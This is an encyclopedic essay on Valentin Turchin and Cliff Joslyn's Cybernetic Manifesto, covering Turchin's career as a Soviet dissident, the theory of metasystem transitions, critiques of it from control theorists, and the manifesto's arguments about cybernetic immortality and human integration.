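# The Cybernetic Manifesto of Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn

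## How Turchin and Joslyn came to write the manifesto

*The Cybernetic Manifesto* is a philosophical text of 21 numbered articles, a few pages long, which Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn circulated by e-mail around the end of 1989 and published in the journal *Kybernetes* in 1990. Turchin was a Soviet émigré who taught computer science at the City College of New York. Joslyn was an American systems theorist at the State University of New York at Binghamton, where he studied what organized wholes of every kind have in common. In the manifesto, they briefly define philosophy and knowledge, then explain evolution as the building of ever higher levels of control. They forecast that some people will join their nervous systems together and so escape death, and in the last article they ask how such integration can be reconciled with human freedom. The manifesto was the first publication of the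 Principia Cybernetica Project, their attempt to build a complete philosophy collaboratively over computer networks.

### Feedback control and control hierarchies

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. It appeals to philosophers because it describes all three with a single vocabulary. Most of the manifesto draws on Turchin's book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). In the preface, he defined cybernetics as the science of relationships, control and organization "in all types of objects", and he thought its concepts applied equally well to societies and to chemistry.

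The engineers' basic notion is feedback control, which means acting against disturbances to keep a variable at a set value. A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the temperature of a room and turns on the heating when the reading is too low. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat turns the heating on until the temperature recovers. It needs no information about the window because it responds to the deviation whatever the cause. How well this works depends on two quantities, called E and K on Principia Cybernetica Web (1996), the website that the project later ran. E measures how sensitive the temperature is to disturbances, and K measures how strongly the system acts on a given deviation. The larger K is relative to E, the closer the room stays to 20 degrees. In a draughty hut with a weak heater, E is large and K is small, so the indoor temperature changes with the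 weather.

A control hierarchy is an arrangement of levels in which each level controls the one below. For example, a thermostat controls a heater, and the person who turns the dial controls the thermostat. That person may be turning it down to save money for something else, and so on up the hierarchy. In *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin*, a review of Turchin's two books, Joslyn (1986) illustrated the same idea with a chain of wants: someone moves a hand to flick a switch, to get some light, to read a report, to be ready for a meeting, to do well at work.

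Turchin believed that living things are control hierarchies and that evolution added the levels one at a time. In Joslyn's paraphrase, the lowest level is movement, which is control over the position of an organism's parts. Reflexes control movement, instincts control reflexes, learning controls instincts, thinking controls learning, and culture controls thinking. Turchin called the step from one level to the next, in which systems are integrated under a newly emerged level of control, a metasystem transition.

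### Turchin's two books and his departure from the Soviet Union

Turchin was born in 1931. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *About Valentin Turchin* (1993), he graduated in theoretical physics from Moscow University in 1952, worked at a physics institute in Obninsk from 1953, and moved to the Keldysh Institute for Applied Mathematics in Moscow in 1964. There he created REFAL, which Joslyn, in his 1990 *Biographical Notes on Valentin Turchin* on the same site, counts among the first programming languages for artificial intelligence.

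Turchin's political troubles began in 1968, when he signed a protest against the crackdown on Soviet dissidents and wrote an essay, "The Inertia of Fear", which circulated underground as a samizdat manuscript. He later expanded the essay into a book. *Samizdat Update, December 1975 (38.20)* (1975), from the dissidents' news bulletin *A Chronicle of Current Events*, summarises the book's first part. Turchin described his views there as positivist and socialist, though not Marxist, and he favoured gradual democratic change. His main thesis was that Soviet totalitarianism "ends up in a static regime". He also argued at length, as a scientist and cyberneticist, against historical materialism, the Marxist theory of history.

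Turchin wrote *The Phenomenon of Science* in 1970, according to Joslyn. It is a much less political work, which traces the growth of control hierarchies from the first living cells to modern scientific theories and industry. In the foreword to the English edition, Loren Graham of Columbia University explained that a leading Soviet publisher had accepted the manuscript and dropped it only after Turchin fell out of favour. Graham also saw a tension between the theory and Turchin's politics. Turchin put great weight on control and compared society to a multicellular organism. He warned that a vulgarized version of the theory could lead to the idea of a fascist-type totalitarian state, but argued that the possibility of vulgarizing a theory is no argument against its truth. Critics of the manifesto raised the same worry two decades later.

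In September 1973 the Soviet press attacked the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, and Turchin published an open letter in his defence. Sakharov recalled in *Sakharov: Years in Exile* that colleagues then denounced Turchin at a staff meeting, and that his institute demoted and finally fired him. Sakharov places him at the Institute of Applied Mathematics at the time, but Graham's account points to an institute for the design of automated construction systems, which dismissed him in July 1974. Other employers blacklisted him. His wife, a mathematician, supported the family while he tutored private students and chaired the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International. American universities invited him to teach in 1974 and 1975, but the Soviet government refused him an exit visa.

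Then the authorities changed their minds rather suddenly. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Those Who Have Left, November 1977 (47.8-3)* (1977) records that investigators questioned Turchin on 4 October 1977 about Alexander Ginzburg, Sakharov's arrested secretary. He refused to answer, and they sent him to the visa office, where officials gave him an exit visa that expired on 15 October. He left on the 14th. When he and a fellow dissident, Kronid Lyubarsky, reached Vienna, they found a tape recorder, cameras and a typewriter missing from their luggage.

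Turchin spent two years at the Courant Institute for Mathematical Sciences in New York before joining City College in 1979. Columbia University Press published his *The Phenomenon of Science* in English in 1977 and a revised *The Inertia of Fear and the Scientific Worldview*, with a fuller cybernetic theory of society, in 1981. According to Joslyn's summary of the later book, Turchin treated religion as a set of ultimate desires, whereas most people define it as a set of beliefs. By Turchin's definition, socialism is a religion whose supreme goal is the integration of mankind. On this account, science cannot supply such goals and can only rule out those that conflict with its findings.

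The book also contains a design for a government that would be a hierarchy without being a tyranny. Turchin distinguished between merely knowing of someone and having close emotional or intellectual contact with them, and he wanted to base politics on close contact. Groups of perhaps ten intimates would each choose a member by consensus to sit in a group one level up, where the representatives would have time to get to know each other. Those groups would send members higher in turn, and any group could recall its representative. With groups of size *v* and a population of *N*, the number of levels is log *N* / log *v*. For five billion people in groups of ten, Joslyn calculated 9.7 levels. The president of the world would need about 87 close relationships, 9 on each level. That may be too many, since the scheme assumes that the number one person can maintain has a limit somewhere below 100.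 The scheme is evidence that when Turchin spoke well of hierarchy, he meant one in which the upper levels depend on the consent of the lower ones.

### What was already in *The Phenomenon of Science*

A good part of the manifesto condenses the last chapter of Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science*, in places almost word for word. The manifesto's idea of a will to immortality comes from this chapter, where Turchin argued that all people protest against death and that every ethical teaching draws its motive force from this protest. Traditional religions turned the protest into belief in an immortal soul, he wrote, but science was making such notions "increasingly abstract and pale", a phrase the manifesto repeats. He replaced them with the hope of making a lasting personal contribution to cosmic evolution, which the manifesto calls creative immortality. The idea that the soul is a form of organization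 of matter, on which the manifesto bases its more radical hope, is also in the chapter.

The manifesto's closing article, on integration and freedom, has the same origin. Turchin saw a contradiction between integrating people ever more tightly into society and keeping them free to create. He rejected individualism, which he thought emptied life of higher meaning, and totalitarianism, which he called "the abortion of social integration" because it destroys the individuals whose creativity it needs. He argued that each gave rise to the other. He believed the contradiction could be resolved because he saw an analogy with the body. Cells that join into an organism go on metabolizing and dividing, and the life of the organism arises through these functions. He saw free creative action as the corresponding human function, so a successful society would have to preserve it. Turchin and Joslyn reproduced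 the analogy in 1989 with few changes, but they reduced the long portrait of the totalitarian citizen to a passing mention of totalitarianism, so readers who first met the argument in the manifesto saw far less of the experience behind it.

Turchin already had "no doubt" that direct exchange of information between nervous systems would become possible, perhaps fairly soon, and he expected a higher system of control to form over the joined network. He left open what this would feel like. Individual minds might go on as before under an alien authority, or they might merge into a "single Supreme Soul", which he found more likely and more attractive. The merged consciousness would in principle be immortal, in the way that the human race is.

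The two texts differ on personal survival. Near the end of the chapter, Turchin asked whether the future superconsciousness might resurrect the individuals who had lived before it. He saw no possibility of this and no need for it in cosmic evolution: "Like the apes from which they originated, people are not worth resurrection." He added that consciousness was still a riddle and that "great surprises are possible". In the manifesto, Turchin and Joslyn call the loss of a human brain in death "an evolutionary absurdity" and put human immortality on evolution's agenda. Strictly speaking, one could hold both views, since reviving the dead is different from keeping the living alive. But in the book Turchin thought it was enough for evolution that a person's works survive, whereas in the manifesto he and Joslyn hold that evolution needs the person to survive.

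The manifesto differs from the book in two other ways. In the book, Turchin placed human beings, and science in particular, at the top of the cosmic hierarchy because he saw no sign of anything higher. The manifesto puts God there, understood in a pantheist spirit as the highest level of control in the universe. The book also ends with anxious questions about whether our descendants would want physical integration at all and whether the human being was perhaps unsuitable material for it. Turchin advised keeping as many variations alive as possible and closing off no path for good. Twelve years later, he and Joslyn instead predicted that probably only a small part of mankind would integrate, and that this part would ultimately control the universe.

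### Joslyn's part

Joslyn knew Turchin's work before he knew him personally. His 1986 review, written from Arlington, Virginia, praised both books as "great works of systems science" but was fairly blunt about their faults. He disliked sentences that gave nature tasks and plans, and complained that "anthropomorphizing or deifying" nature confused the already difficult job of explaining purposeful behaviour scientifically. He thought it strange that a cyberneticist would leave out entropy and barely mention information theory. He also saw a problem at the top of the hierarchy of control, where a new level is supposed to appear after the level it controls, yet human thought and culture had surely developed together.

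Turchin and Joslyn came into contact in 1987, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *History of the Principia Cybernetica Project*. Turchin already had a philosophy and wanted to present it as an integrated, hierarchically organized system written by many people. Joslyn, a systems theorist and software engineer, proposed that contributors write in hypertext, which consists of separate units of text joined by links that a reader can follow in different orders. They would work together by e-mail and publish electronically. This was several years before the project had a website. Hypertext suited Turchin's aim better than a printed book, which has one order of pages, because a network of linked texts can hold several hierarchies at once and grow as contributors add to it.

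Turchin and Joslyn founded the project together and wrote two documents to launch it, a general proposal for how the work would proceed and the manifesto, which set out their beliefs. These beliefs were mostly Turchin's, and Joslyn did not immediately accept all of them. He initially objected to including the passage on pantheism, consistent with his remarks on deifying nature, but gradually came to see value in extending the ideas of freedom and control to the whole cosmos.

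### From e-mail to print

The date of the manifesto's first appearance is a little uncertain. The copy on Principia Cybernetica Web is dated October 1989. According to the project's history, Joslyn posted "the relevant documents" that autumn on CYBSYS-L, an e-mail list for people working in cybernetics and systems. But the general proposal, Joslyn and Turchin's *Introduction to the 'Principia Cybernetica' Project* (1989), went out on the list on 23 December, just after autumn ended, and the website files that message as the project's first public introduction. The proposal cites the manifesto as a 1989 work "to be published". Joslyn and Turchin therefore probably finished the text in October, and they may have posted it at any time between then and the end of the year. It was certainly in circulation by 4 January 1990, when Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist who soon became the project's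 third editor, discussed its contents in his *Comments on the Principia Cybernetica Project* (1990).

*Kybernetes* published Turchin and Joslyn's manifesto in two parts in 1990, both under the heading "Communications". *The Cybernetic Manifesto (Part I)* appeared in volume 19, number 2, on pages 63 and 64. Its abstract describes it as a "discussion document" on the philosophy of cybernetics and its bearing on human values. *The Cybernetic Manifesto (Part II)* followed in number 3, on pages 52 to 55.

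Turchin and Joslyn wanted a discussion. They intended the manifesto's strong tone to provoke a reaction, as they and Heylighen acknowledged in the project's history, and this helps explain why it makes such large claims with so little argument. The first article is three short sentences, including "Philosophy is important." A later one calls people who choose not to integrate "human plankton". Heylighen wrote that he completely agreed with the philosophy. Others on CYBSYS-L objected, sometimes heatedly, and the editors reviewed the project's wording more carefully.

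## What the manifesto says about knowledge, control and evolution

Turchin and Joslyn's forecasts about immortality depend on a theory of evolution, which they set out in the first nine articles. They start with knowledge because they count philosophy, "the putting of our thought and language in order", as part of it.

### Knowledge, will and God

In article 2 of the version on Principia Cybernetica Web, a system has knowledge if it contains a model of some part of reality as the system perceives it. A model is "a recursive generator of predictions about the world", which the system uses to decide what to do. "Recursive" means roughly that the model can be applied to its own results, so a short rule can yield any number of predictions. For example, someone who knows that full moons come about 29.5 days apart can predict the next one from the last, use that prediction to predict the one after,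 and pick a night for a walk without a torch.

By this definition, knowledge requires a knower. Turchin and Joslyn call a law or proposition that belongs to no subject "a logical absurdity". They think knowledge results from the knower's interaction with its environment, so it isn't merely subjective. An observer can ask whether someone else's model is true, but then becomes another knower with their own model. Turchin and Joslyn want to define meaning and truth along these lines but leave that for later.

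Knowledge narrows a system's options but doesn't determine which one it will take. In *Knowledge and will*, Joslyn and Turchin (1993) illustrated this with a remark they credited to an unnamed American philosopher, that you can't learn where you want to go from a train timetable, however carefully you study it. Something else has to choose the destination, and they call it the will.

Article 3 extends this picture from travellers to the whole of nature. Turchin and Joslyn treat freedom as a basic property of things. Natural laws limit it but need not fix the course of events, so they infer that some agency must choose among the possibilities the laws leave open. They call any such agency a will, and a will controls a system when the actions it chooses limit the system's freedom. This definition of control is odd for cyberneticists, because a thermostat chooses nothing. They can reply that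 a thermostat belongs to a hierarchy headed by the person who chose the temperature.

In *Determinism vs. Freedom*, which he wrote in 1991 and which appears on Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin defended the idea that indeterminacy implies an agent that chooses. He argued that quantum mechanics had refuted determinism and that the most general laws of nature are conservation laws, which restrict events without prescribing them. The conservation laws are weak evidence, since energy and momentum are also conserved in Newton's mechanics, which is deterministic. Quantum mechanics is better evidence, although some interpretations of it, such as David Bohm's, are deterministic too.

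Even if nature is indeterministic, it doesn't follow that an agent chooses what happens. Quantum theory gives the probability that a radium atom will decay in the next hour, and physicists don't need anyone to choose the moment. Turchin added an agent on the basis of introspection, arguing that what looks like quantum unpredictability from outside is, from within, our free will. At most, this applies to beings with inner experience. It also assumes that human choices are quantum events, and if they were random, it would be hard to see why they belonged to the person. Turchin held that free will is "primary" and can't be derived from anything else. In that case, the agent is one of his premises, although article 3 presents it as a conclusion.

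"Will" could instead mean whatever settles an outcome, including chance. Article 3 would then be true by definition, but the radium atom would also have a will, and the word would no longer imply goals or preferences. Joslyn came close to this definition in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Foundational Concepts* (1992), where he wrote that the same subject appears as "God, nature, or chance" from inside and as a willing agent from outside. This reverses Turchin's perspectives, in which the will is visible from within.

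Article 4 needs a richer sense of "control". It describes God as the highest level of control in the universe, related to the universe as a person's will is to the body, and treats natural law and evolution as manifestations of God's will. Turchin and Joslyn give no argument that the universe has a highest level of control. Organisms may well be control hierarchies, but it doesn't follow that the universe as a whole is one.

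Heylighen agreed with the manifesto's philosophy, but in January 1990 he objected to the words "God", "Soul" and "Cosmic Creativity", and to similar capitalized words. He could accept the definitions, but thought that readers would interpret the words through their emotional associations in the wider culture. In his view, a longer text might have introduced them late, as concepts derived from more formal ones, but the manifesto was too short for that and would be better without them. He also worried that religious words could put off researchers who might otherwise join the project, because people at the Free University of Brussels, where he had trained, were very sensitive to any confusion of science with religion.

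Heylighen called these matters stylistic, which seems too generous in the case of God. Even without the word "God", article 4 would still contain a claim about the world, that a single will stands over the universe. When he and Turchin reused the passage in Principia Cybernetica Web's *God* (1997), written with Paul Harrison, they presented it only as one option alongside atheism and agnosticism.

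### The metasystem transition

Article 5 briefly defines the metasystem transition as the joining of several systems under a new level of control. *The Metasystem Transition*, which Turchin and Joslyn first wrote in 1993 and which appears on Principia Cybernetica Web, gives a more exact definition. When a new system S′ unites some number of copies of any system S, possibly with variations, and includes a mechanism that controls their behaviour and production, S′ is a metasystem with respect to S, and its creation is a metasystem transition. S is the scope of the transition, and the number of systems it integrates is its scale. When a state forms an army, for example, the scope is the individual conscript and the scale is the number of conscripts. The scale can be as small as one, if a new level of control appears over a single system.

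They added a functional test for cases where nobody knows the exact structure. Each level of a hierarchy has a characteristic activity. If A is the activity of the top level before the transition, and A′ is the activity of the new level, then

control of A = A′

Their example of the computer illustrates this. Suppose someone wants to calculate 3 × 4 + 2 × 5. On a mechanical calculator, she multiplies 3 by 4, writes down 12, multiplies 2 by 5 and adds the 12 to get 22. The machine's highest activity is arithmetic, and she decides which operation comes next. In the design associated with the mathematician John von Neumann, the computer stores these steps as data in a program. The hardware does the same arithmetic, but the program controls the order of operations, so A is arithmetic and A′ is the running of a program. With Fortran, which Turchin and Joslyn count as the first machine-independent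 programming language, she types in the formula and a compiler translates it into a program. That makes three levels of control, with the user above them.

The computer meets the functional test more easily than the full definition, because a program doesn't produce arithmetic units. The compiler's control is also fairly limited, since it normally finishes before the program runs and does nothing if the program then goes wrong.

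A new level of control takes away some of the parts' freedom, but Joslyn (1992) pointed out in *Freedom and Constraint in a Metasystem Transition* that the whole may become freer and more adaptable. He described two extremes. In an isolated gas at equilibrium, the temperature and pressure are constant while the molecules move in the greatest possible disorder, so all the freedom is in the parts. In a machine, the structure forces every part along a fixed path.

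### Evolution from above and by trial and error

Article 6 calls the metasystem transition "the quantum of evolution", meaning the unit in which evolution proceeds. Turchin and Joslyn list four large ones: the formation of self-duplicating molecules, of multicellular organisms, of intelligent organisms and of human society. Their later page gives a finer sequence from the first organs of motion to culture:

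- control of position = movement
- control of movement = irritability, or simple reflex
- control of irritability = complex reflex
- control of reflex = associating, or conditional reflex
- control of associating = human thinking
- control of human thinking = culture

A simple reflex makes an animal move when something touches it. Associating lets the animal learn to respond to a new signal, as Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that came before food. Each line describes control of the activity named on the right of the line above.

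The manifesto gives two accounts of how metasystem transitions happen, and they are hard to reconcile. In article 5, a metasystem transition is by definition a creative act. The system's own structure and logic cannot direct it alone, and it must come from outside causes, from "above". In article 6, the major transitions happen through the trial and error of natural selection, which requires nothing above the system.

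Turchin worked out the trial-and-error account in 1999, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Trial-and-error in a Metasystem Transition*. In his example, components form a chain and only one order is stable. Five components have 5! = 120 possible orders, so random collisions will find the stable one fairly soon. Fifty components have 50! possible orders, a 65-digit number, which makes the search hopeless. Building in stages makes it much shorter. If groups of five can form stable blocks, fifty components make ten blocks in up to 1,200 trials, 120 for each block. The ten blocks then form two larger blocks in up to 240 more trials, and those two have only 2 possible orders, for a total of at most 1,442 trials.

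This is a good argument that complex things will have parts within parts, provided the intermediate blocks are stable on their own. Turchin wrote that the controller is "just the laws of physics". If so, "above" can only mean outside the original system, as when the environment breaks up unstable arrangements and leaves stable ones. A pantheist could still call this guidance from above, since in article 4 natural laws are an expression of God's will, but the guidance would add nothing to physics and chance. The stronger reading fits computers better, because engineers outside the machine added the stored program to arithmetic hardware, where it had not arisen by chance.

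The calculation also doesn't explain why hierarchies of control arise. It explains only hierarchies of structure, and Turchin simply added that a control hierarchy grows up "in parallel". A salt crystal, for example, is a stable arrangement of smaller units, but it does not control its ions the way a nervous system controls muscles.

### Human intelligence, language and reason

In article 7, Turchin and Joslyn trace human intelligence to one metasystem transition, which gave humans control over how they associate mental representations. Pavlov's dogs connected a sound with food because the experimenter presented them together. A person can decide that a knot in a handkerchief will mean "ring the dentist", and the connection holds although the two have never occurred together. Turchin and Joslyn think that imagination, language, self-consciousness, goal-setting, humour, the arts and the sciences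 can all be understood in this way. This is plausible for imagination and planning, which involve calling up ideas at will, but humour needs much more explanation than the article gives in its two sentences.

Heylighen applied the same formula to predict the next step. He argued that people today deliberately recombine concepts but do not construct the concepts themselves in a controlled way. At the next level of evolution they would be able to do so, and could overcome the most important limits of rational thought.

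Article 8 moves from the individual to society. Human societies differ in kind from animal ones because people can create language as well as use it. Language lets people communicate and also build models of reality, such as scientific theories, that nature did not give the brain. Turchin and Joslyn compare these two functions to those of the nervous system in a multicellular body. They regard language as a single extension of everyone's brain, a shared model of reality that all members of society try to improve and that preserves the experience of earlier generations.

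In article 9 they extend the comparison, describing a society's body as all its people and everything they have made, and its physiology as its culture. They write that with human society, conscious effort replaces natural selection as the mechanism of evolution. Variation and selection now take place inside the human brain, and evolution becomes many times faster. This begins "the era of Reason", in which the individual becomes a point of concentration of the Cosmic Creativity that bothered Heylighen.

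It is easy to accept that evolution speeds up in culture. An engineer can reject twenty bridge designs on paper in the time it takes to build one, whereas natural selection acts only on variants that already exist. But the change of mechanism is less complete than the article implies. Heylighen and Turchin (1996) argued in *The trial-and-error method* that evolution will occur with or without foreknowledge to guide the trials, as long as bad ones disappear and good ones persist. On that view, conscious effort is a faster form of trial and error. Much of the selection also happens outside any single brain, as when other scientists test a theory, which fits article 8's shared model better than article 9's creative individual.

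### Does society control thought?

The last line of the sequence, in which culture controls thinking, met its most searching criticism late in 1990, in an e-mail discussion on CSGnet that was not about the manifesto and never mentioned it by name. CSGnet was the list of the Control Systems Group, whose members studied living things as feedback control systems and followed William Powers, who wrote *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). One member, the psychologist Richard Marken, had asked Joslyn how his interest in evolution related to control theory and whether he had modelled any of it.

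Joslyn's reply of 30 November, in the log of CSGnet (1990), sketched the theory he shared with his colleagues. It was Turchin's hierarchy with society at the top, in which society controls thought, thought controls learning, and so on down through instincts and reflexes to movement and the positions of an organism's parts. He called this "much simplified". He wrote that they had no hope of modelling the whole hierarchy but were trying to model the basic process of a metasystem transition.

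Gary Cziko, an educational psychologist who ran the list, liked the general idea but replied that the two lowest steps "make no sense at all within control theory". Marken explained that this was because a control system keeps its own perception at a chosen value by varying its outward movements as needed. In one of his experiments, a subject used a mouse to change the width of a four-sided figure on a screen and tried to keep its "size" constant while the computer kept changing its height. The subject might have been controlling the area, the perimeter or something else. If a figure 4 units high and 5 wide doubles in height, its width must shrink to 2.5 to keep the area constant, but to 1 to keep the perimeter constant. Marken found that subjects' responses fitted height times width better than height plus width. He argued to Joslyn that words such as "size", "movement" and "reflex" describe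 what an observer sees, and that only a test can identify what the organism controls.

Powers's general test was that if A controls B, A changes its action whenever something disturbs B, to keep B from changing much. A also determines the state in which B stays. He argued that society meets neither condition. If he changed his mind about something, society would not act to restore the old thought, and it had no way of knowing what he thought. Society could influence him, but he distinguished influence from control. The next day, in the December log of CSGnet (1990), he summed up his view as "society proposes, the individual disposes".

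He also doubted the order of the lower levels, though not for Cziko's reason. He agreed that control of motion ranks above control of position. But he regarded a reflex as a low-level control system, and he put the reflex that regulates muscular force at the bottom of his hierarchy. Reflexes therefore could not all rank above movement, as they do in Joslyn's and Turchin's sequences. His hierarchy did not include instincts as a level.

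Joslyn had already admitted that he had not read Powers, and on 2 December he conceded the main point, answering the charge of using "control" loosely with "I suspect you're right". He called the schema "a first approximation" and said he hoped to work Powers's views into the theory. He had also raised his own doubt about the top step in his reply to Cziko on 30 November. The other levels appeared one after another, he wrote, but human society is as old as human beings, and many animals have societies too.

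Izhak Bar-Kana, a control engineer at Drexel University, defended the idea that society controls thought. Engineers distinguish open-loop control, in which a controller acts on a model of the system without measuring the result, from closed-loop control, which measures the result and corrects it. Bar-Kana thought that a free society controls thought mostly in open loop and a coercive society in closed loop. In his account, ancient slavery lasted a long time under open-loop control because governments had fairly accurate models of owners and slaves, but they could not detect the slow drift that eventually made the models wrong. A Stalinist state monitored nearly every word and destroyed itself by correcting too forcefully. He argued that both were control systems, since "even a bad control system is a control system".

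Bar-Kana's Stalinist state passes Powers's test for controlling speech, but not thought. The police can hear a forbidden opinion and punish the speaker until he stops expressing it. They cannot observe what he thinks, and Bar-Kana conceded that private thought had disappeared only "apparently". Turchin lost his job for publicly defending Sakharov, but went on thinking as before. The free society's open-loop control fails the test because it does not react when someone's thinking changes. So the societies that come closest to controlling thought in Powers's sense are the totalitarian ones that Turchin had spent years opposing. The computer scientist Joseph Goguen objected to the word "control" on political grounds, but Powers's objection holds regardless of one's politics.

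Joslyn returned to the problem in *Semantic Control Systems* (1995), published in a special issue of *World Futures* on metasystem transitions. The paper separated two things that the project had called control. In the broad sense, one system controls another if its actions limit the other's freedom. This is close to the manifesto's definition, but without the will. A valley controls a ball in this sense, because the ball rolls to the bottom and stays there. The narrower sense is feedback control, which would require the ball to stay at one point on the slope while the valley changed shape or gravity grew stronger. Joslyn accepted that control theorists mean feedback control. If stability were enough, he argued, every stable form in the universe would count as a control system and the term would be useless.

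Joslyn used an imaginary organism to show how much information feedback control requires. The organism lives where warm water lies above cold. It can be too hot, too cold or just right, and it can go up, go down or do nothing. There are 3³ = 27 possible rules for matching actions to temperatures. Only three keep it in place, because it must go down when too hot and up when too cold, but can take any of the three actions when comfortable. Selecting those three rules takes log₂(27/3), or about 3.17 bits of information, which natural selection has to supply. He concluded that feedback control exists only where there is life. Machines such as thermostats have it because living designers gave it to them, along with their goals.

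Powers (1995) also tied control to life in *The origins of purpose*, a paper in the same issue on the first metasystem transitions. Organisms use stored energy to turn small deviations into large actions, and he found that inanimate nature generally has no such amplification.

Joslyn's paper therefore answered Powers on the meaning of "control" but did not discuss his example, whether society controls thought. Joslyn also left open which kind of control a metasystem transition creates. He leaned towards feedback control, which he thought would make for a richer theory, and noted that it would disqualify some chemical systems that merely settle into stable patterns. Requiring feedback would also disqualify the compiler, which does not correct a running program, and the first multicellular organisms, which, as Turchin and Joslyn describe them, had no control beyond the physical forces that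 held their cells together. If the broad sense of control is enough, all these cases count, and so does culture's influence on thought, but so does the valley's effect on the ball.

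## What the manifesto says about immortality, integration and freedom

From article 10 on, Turchin and Joslyn apply their theory of evolution to the future. In the text on Principia Cybernetica Web, they predict that the integration of people will continue in two dimensions they call width and depth.

Integration in width continues what is already happening. Existing cultures grow into a world society with a world government, and the biosphere becomes one ecological system under human control. Turchin and Joslyn add that everyone has a duty to preserve the species and the ecosystem, and to maximize the potential for further integration and evolution. They don't describe the world government, although Turchin had designed one in his second book.

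Integration in depth means joining people's nervous systems directly to form human super-beings, for example with a cable that let one person remember another's childhood. A treaty between two countries, by contrast, would be integration in width. The Cybernetic Manifesto also presents integration in depth as a way for an individual to become immortal (Article 11), but it isn't obvious why it would be. A super-being could outlive all its founding members, just as a brain survives the death of one of its neurons, without preserving any of them. A member would survive only if, before her brain died, the rest of the network took over whatever makes her the person she is.

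Heylighen also looked forward to human super-beings and thought the transition had already begun, but he saw it as a change in thinking that gives people control over how they form concepts. A doctor today can combine the concepts of fever, rash and contagion to describe a new disease, but she learned those concepts from other people. After Heylighen's transition, she would have a systematic way to make new distinctions whenever the old ones lumped together patients who needed different treatments. This fits the fuller definition of a metasystem transition, in which the new level controls the production of the systems below it as well as their behaviour. Heylighen's transition doesn't require anyone to connect nervous systems or live forever, so researchers can work on it now. But scientists already invent concepts deliberately, as Rudolf Clausius did with entropy in 1865, so Heylighen may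 have been describing a gradual improvement rather than a new level.

### The will to immortality and its three forms

In Article 12, Turchin and Joslyn explain why immortality matters so much to them. Living creatures have hierarchies of goals and pursue lower goals for the sake of higher ones. An animal is born with its highest goals, survival and reproduction, but people choose theirs freely, which is why history contains so many religious and ethical teachings. Turchin and Joslyn nevertheless think that all these teachings share the will to immortality. Animals want to live, but people also know that they will die, so their will to live grows into a will to live forever.

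In *Will for immortality* (1993), published on Principia Cybernetica Web, Joslyn, Turchin and Heylighen describe the moment, usually in childhood, when someone first realizes that death is inevitable and feels "cornered". They admit that some people try to forget this and succeed. Some ethical teachings also respond to death without encouraging a wish to live forever. Epicurus wanted his followers to lose the longing for immortality, and many Buddhists hope for an end to rebirth.

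The manifesto distinguishes three kinds of immortality. Metaphysical immortality is the survival of the soul taught by traditional religions. Turchin (1991), in *Metaphysical immortality*, counted reincarnation as a form of it and objected that physical reality plays no part in forming the concept.

Creative immortality is survival through a lasting contribution to evolution. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Creative immortality*, Turchin gave the examples of Aristotle and Newton, whose work still shapes science although few people read them. He also retold the story of Archimedes asking a Roman soldier to kill him but spare his drawings. Turchin wrote that acts that go against evolution will be "erased from the memory of the world". This seems like wishful thinking, since destructive acts, such as killing the last great auk, can also have permanent effects. Creative immortality also depends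 on the survival of humankind, which he accepted could destroy itself.

Cybernetic immortality would be the survival of the person. Article 15 describes a human being as a form of organization of matter, with the soul or consciousness at the highest level of its control hierarchy. Turchin and Joslyn think this organization can survive the replacement of some of its material, and perhaps all of it. Partial replacement is uncontroversial, because bodies constantly exchange atoms while the person goes on. Survival through complete replacement is harder to defend, because if engineers could rebuild someone's organization in another material, they could presumably do it twice, and the two results could not both be the original person. Turchin and Joslyn mention in article 17 that immortal persons might reproduce themselves in different materials, but they don't discuss which copy, if any, would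 be the original person.

A simpler hope would be to stop ageing. In *Biological immortality*, Turchin (1991) was sceptical of this, partly because ageing may be too deeply rooted in how the body works to remove. He also thought that repeating the same actions and feelings forever would be a nightmare. Accidents would also still kill people. At a risk of 1 in 2,000 each year, they would kill half of a population that never aged within about 1,400 years.

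Turchin and Joslyn want cybernetic immortality to provide the highest goals, as religion used to. They concede in article 20 that the idea is still "very abstract and vague", and that people today can think realistically only in terms of creative immortality. In article 18 they expect only a small part of mankind to want it enough to integrate. This is a bigger difficulty, because a hope that most people would turn down could hardly supply the ultimate values of a global civilization.

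Heylighen saw no need for a separate will to immortality. In his comments of January 1990, he argued that natural selection already favours stable systems, since stable systems tend to survive and unstable ones to disappear. By stability he meant a lasting identity in something that grows and adapts. If someone's ultimate goal is to maintain such an identity, he wrote, all her other values follow as means to it. He called the principle of selection a tautology. Heylighen (1991), in *Workbook of the 1st Principia Cybernetica Workshop*, treated this as an advantage, because a philosophy that starts from the principle doesn't have to assume God or fixed laws of nature.

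But no one can derive a goal from a tautology about what survives. With his "if", Heylighen leaves the person to choose survival as her goal, and that choice is much the same as Turchin and Joslyn's will to immortality. Natural selection also doesn't favour the survival of persons. By Heylighen's own later account, it preserves genes, and bodies are disposable.

### The argument that death is an evolutionary absurdity

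Article 16 contains the manifesto's main argument for immortality. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. In biological evolution, change comes from mutations in genes, and nature tests genes by the bodies they produce.
2. Older bodies therefore had to die to make room for newer ones.
3. In the evolution of culture, change comes from the human brain, which is no longer the object of the experiment.
4. Killing human beings therefore does nothing for evolution and destroys a source of creativity.
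5. So the death of a person is unjustifiable, "an evolutionary absurdity".

In *The Evolutionary Causes of Aging and Death* (1997), published on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen rejected the claim that older bodies had to die. He relied on the disposable soma (body) theory, which holds that an organism has limited resources and can't use the same ones for both repairing itself and reproducing. He estimated that people in a natural environment lived for 20 to 30 years on average. If hunger, predators and disease were a constant risk that killed people at 25 on average, only about 2 in 100 would reach the age of 100 even if nobody aged, and practically nobody would reach 1,000. Genes that kept the body repaired for a thousand years would therefore gain almost nothing. In experiments that support the theory, researchers doubled the life span of fruit flies within a few years by letting them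 reproduce only at an advanced age.

On this view, death is a side effect of selection for early reproduction. Bacteria reproduce by splitting and don't appear to age, yet they evolve. Heylighen complained that the manifesto treated nature as an intelligent agent that looks ahead. Joslyn had made the same complaint about Turchin's books in 1986, before he co-wrote the manifesto.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the mistaken claim that death served evolution. If it never did, the case for death is even weaker. But then it is hard to see why death would have become absurd, since it was never part of a plan that has since changed.

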